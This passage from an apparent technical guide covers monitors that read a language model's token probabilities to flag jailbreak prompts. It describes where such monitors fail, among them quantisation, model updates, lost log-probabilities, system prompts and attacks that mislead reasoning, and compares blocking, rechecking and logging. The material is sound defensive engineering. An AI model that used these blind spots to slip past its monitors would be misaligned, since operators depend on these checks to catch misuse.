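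Kainan and Zychlinski avoided the problem by inserting an empty thinking phase, so that the next token was the first of the answer. A provider could do the same as a separate check, reading the first-token distribution after an empty thinking phase and then letting the model reason as usual. The check would need little computation, because the two versions of the input differ only in the last few template tokens and the model can reuse its computation for the rest. However, it would measure how the model responds without reasoning, so it might miss an attack that works by misleading the reasoning.

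A customer could imitate this check on a model such as GPT-6 Luna by sending each prompt twice, once with reasoning effort set to "none". The customer would pay for the second request, and the scores would come from a different configuration from the one that produces the user's answer.

A provider can also score every token of the reasoning, but each token adds a chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 0.001% per token, 2,000 tokens have about a 2% chance of triggering at least one. OpenAI's customers cannot score reasoning tokens, because the API returns them encrypted and offers log-probabilities only for the model's messages.

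To find the best position for a given model, an operator can record the token distributions at the start of the reasoning, at its end and at the first token of the answer, using the same attacks and harmless prompts for each position. The operator can then compare the detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

### Changes that can invalidate the threshold

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. The rounding slightly changes the logits, often with little visible effect on the replies. Hu and colleagues built MULI detectors on ordinary and quantised versions of Llama 2. The table gives the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat that each detector caught at three false positive rates.

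| Version of Llama 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 82.32% | 43.92% | 27.35% |
| 7B, quantised | 62.71% | 18.23% | 0.55% |
| 13B | 81.22% | 46.13% | 27.07% |
| 13B, quantised | 63.81% | 24.03% | 0.28% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, quantisation more than halved the 7B detector's detection rate, to no better than the 18.51% caught by a detector built on TinyLlama, a much smaller model. Accuracy at the best threshold fell only from 97.86% to 96.50%, so an operator who checked accuracy alone would hardly notice the drop in detections. MULI may be especially sensitive to rounding because it relies on the log-probabilities of very unlikely tokens. These figures come from detectors built separately for each version, so an operator who quantised a model and kept the old classifier might lose even more detections.

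Model updates can have a similar effect. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. Requesting a fixed version avoids these updates, but not every change. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images without renaming either model, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

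The API may also stop returning the probabilities a monitor needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier but now failed. Another user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave errors when asked for two or more. Those three models still returned the log-probability of the generated token. Under greedy decoding that is enough for FJD and SENTRY, but entropy and SPD also need the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. An operator should therefore decide in advance whether to let prompts through unmonitored or send them to a different filter when the probabilities are missing.

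A system prompt can shift the scores considerably, as telling Vicuna to begin with "Sure, here is" did for SPD. A provider whose customers write their own system prompts should measure the false positive rate under a range of such prompts. If the rate varies widely, a single threshold will be too strict for some customers and too lenient for others.

Sampling settings can affect detection. If the software reads the probabilities after applying the temperature, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.988 and 0.012. This moves the top token above a confidence threshold of 0.95 and reverses the result. Reading the logits before any scaling prevents this at the first token. At later positions, the distribution still depends on which tokens the model drew, so SPD and SENTRY need to be calibrated at the sampling settings the service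 uses.

An operator can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts after every update and tracking the daily share of flagged traffic. On 100,000 harmless prompts a day, a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate should flag about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the prompts are independent. If the monitor flags 150, the model or the traffic has probably changed, or somebody is running a series of attacks. A fall to 50 also needs checking, because the monitor may have begun to miss attacks.

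Storing each prompt's features makes recalibration easier. SPD uses 250 numbers per prompt, which take up about 1 KB at four bytes each, or 1 GB for a million prompts. MULI uses more than 30,000 numbers per prompt on Llama 2, or about 120 GB for a million prompts.

### Blocking, checking again or logging

Blocking is the only response that prevents harm without further checks, and it works best when the score is ready before the user sees any text. MULI meets this condition because it needs only the first token's distribution. Hu and colleagues point out that if a filter needs the complete reply, the provider may be left trying to erase text the user has already read. Blocking also denies replies to harmless users whom the monitor flags, so it suits only a detector with a very low false positive rate on the service's own traffic.

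An operator can instead pause the reply and send the prompt to a slower, more accurate classifier. OpenAI already accepts some delay for safety checks. According to the GPT-5.6 section of its *Using GPT-6*, classifiers for cyber and biology misuse check the output as the model writes it and can pause a reply for several seconds. OpenAI warns that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to get moderation scores for the prompt and the reply along with OpenAI's response. These scores could serve as the follow-up check or replace a monitor where log-probabilities are unavailable.

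Logging a flag for later review doesn't delay anyone, but it doesn't stop the harmful reply either. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour rather than adversarial suffixes. The monitoring runs alongside the model's work and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review.

Logs also let an operator combine weak evidence from several prompts. With a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user who sends 20 prompts has about a one in 1,000 chance of triggering three or more flags if the errors are independent. Often they won't be, because a programmer whose code triggers one false alarm will probably trigger others. To combine flags, the operator must also know which prompts came from the same user. OpenAI, for example, asks customers who serve individuals to send a stable user identifier with each request.

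### A two-stage example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. The slow classifier takes one second of computing time per prompt and flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts it checks. A person spends two minutes on each flagged prompt.

The probability monitor selects which prompts to send to the slow classifier. At a strict threshold, it sends 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts. At a loose threshold, it sends 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts.

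| Arrangement | Prompts checked by the slow classifier | Computing time | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 278 hours | 90 | 9,999 | 336 hours |
| Loose monitor, then slow classifier | 100,089 | 28 hours | 89 | 1,000 | 36 hours |
| Strict monitor, then slow classifier | 20,093 | 5.6 hours | 86 | 200 | 9.5 hours |

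Adding the loose monitor causes one more attack to be missed but saves 90% of the computing and reviewing time. The strict monitor misses three or four more attacks but reduces the reviewing to about one working day for one person. A false positive rate too high for automatic blocking can therefore be acceptable in a monitor that only selects prompts for a closer look. At SPD's published false positive rate on GPT-4o-mini, about 13% of harmless prompts would go to the slow classifier.

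The savings in review time depend on the two detectors making different mistakes, but a harmless question about explosives or a page of unusual code could mislead both. If the slow classifier flagged 10% of the harmless prompts it received from the strict monitor, instead of 1%, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day, and the share of alerts that are real attacks would fall from 30% to 4%. An operator should therefore measure the slow classifier's error rate on prompts that the monitor has already flagged.
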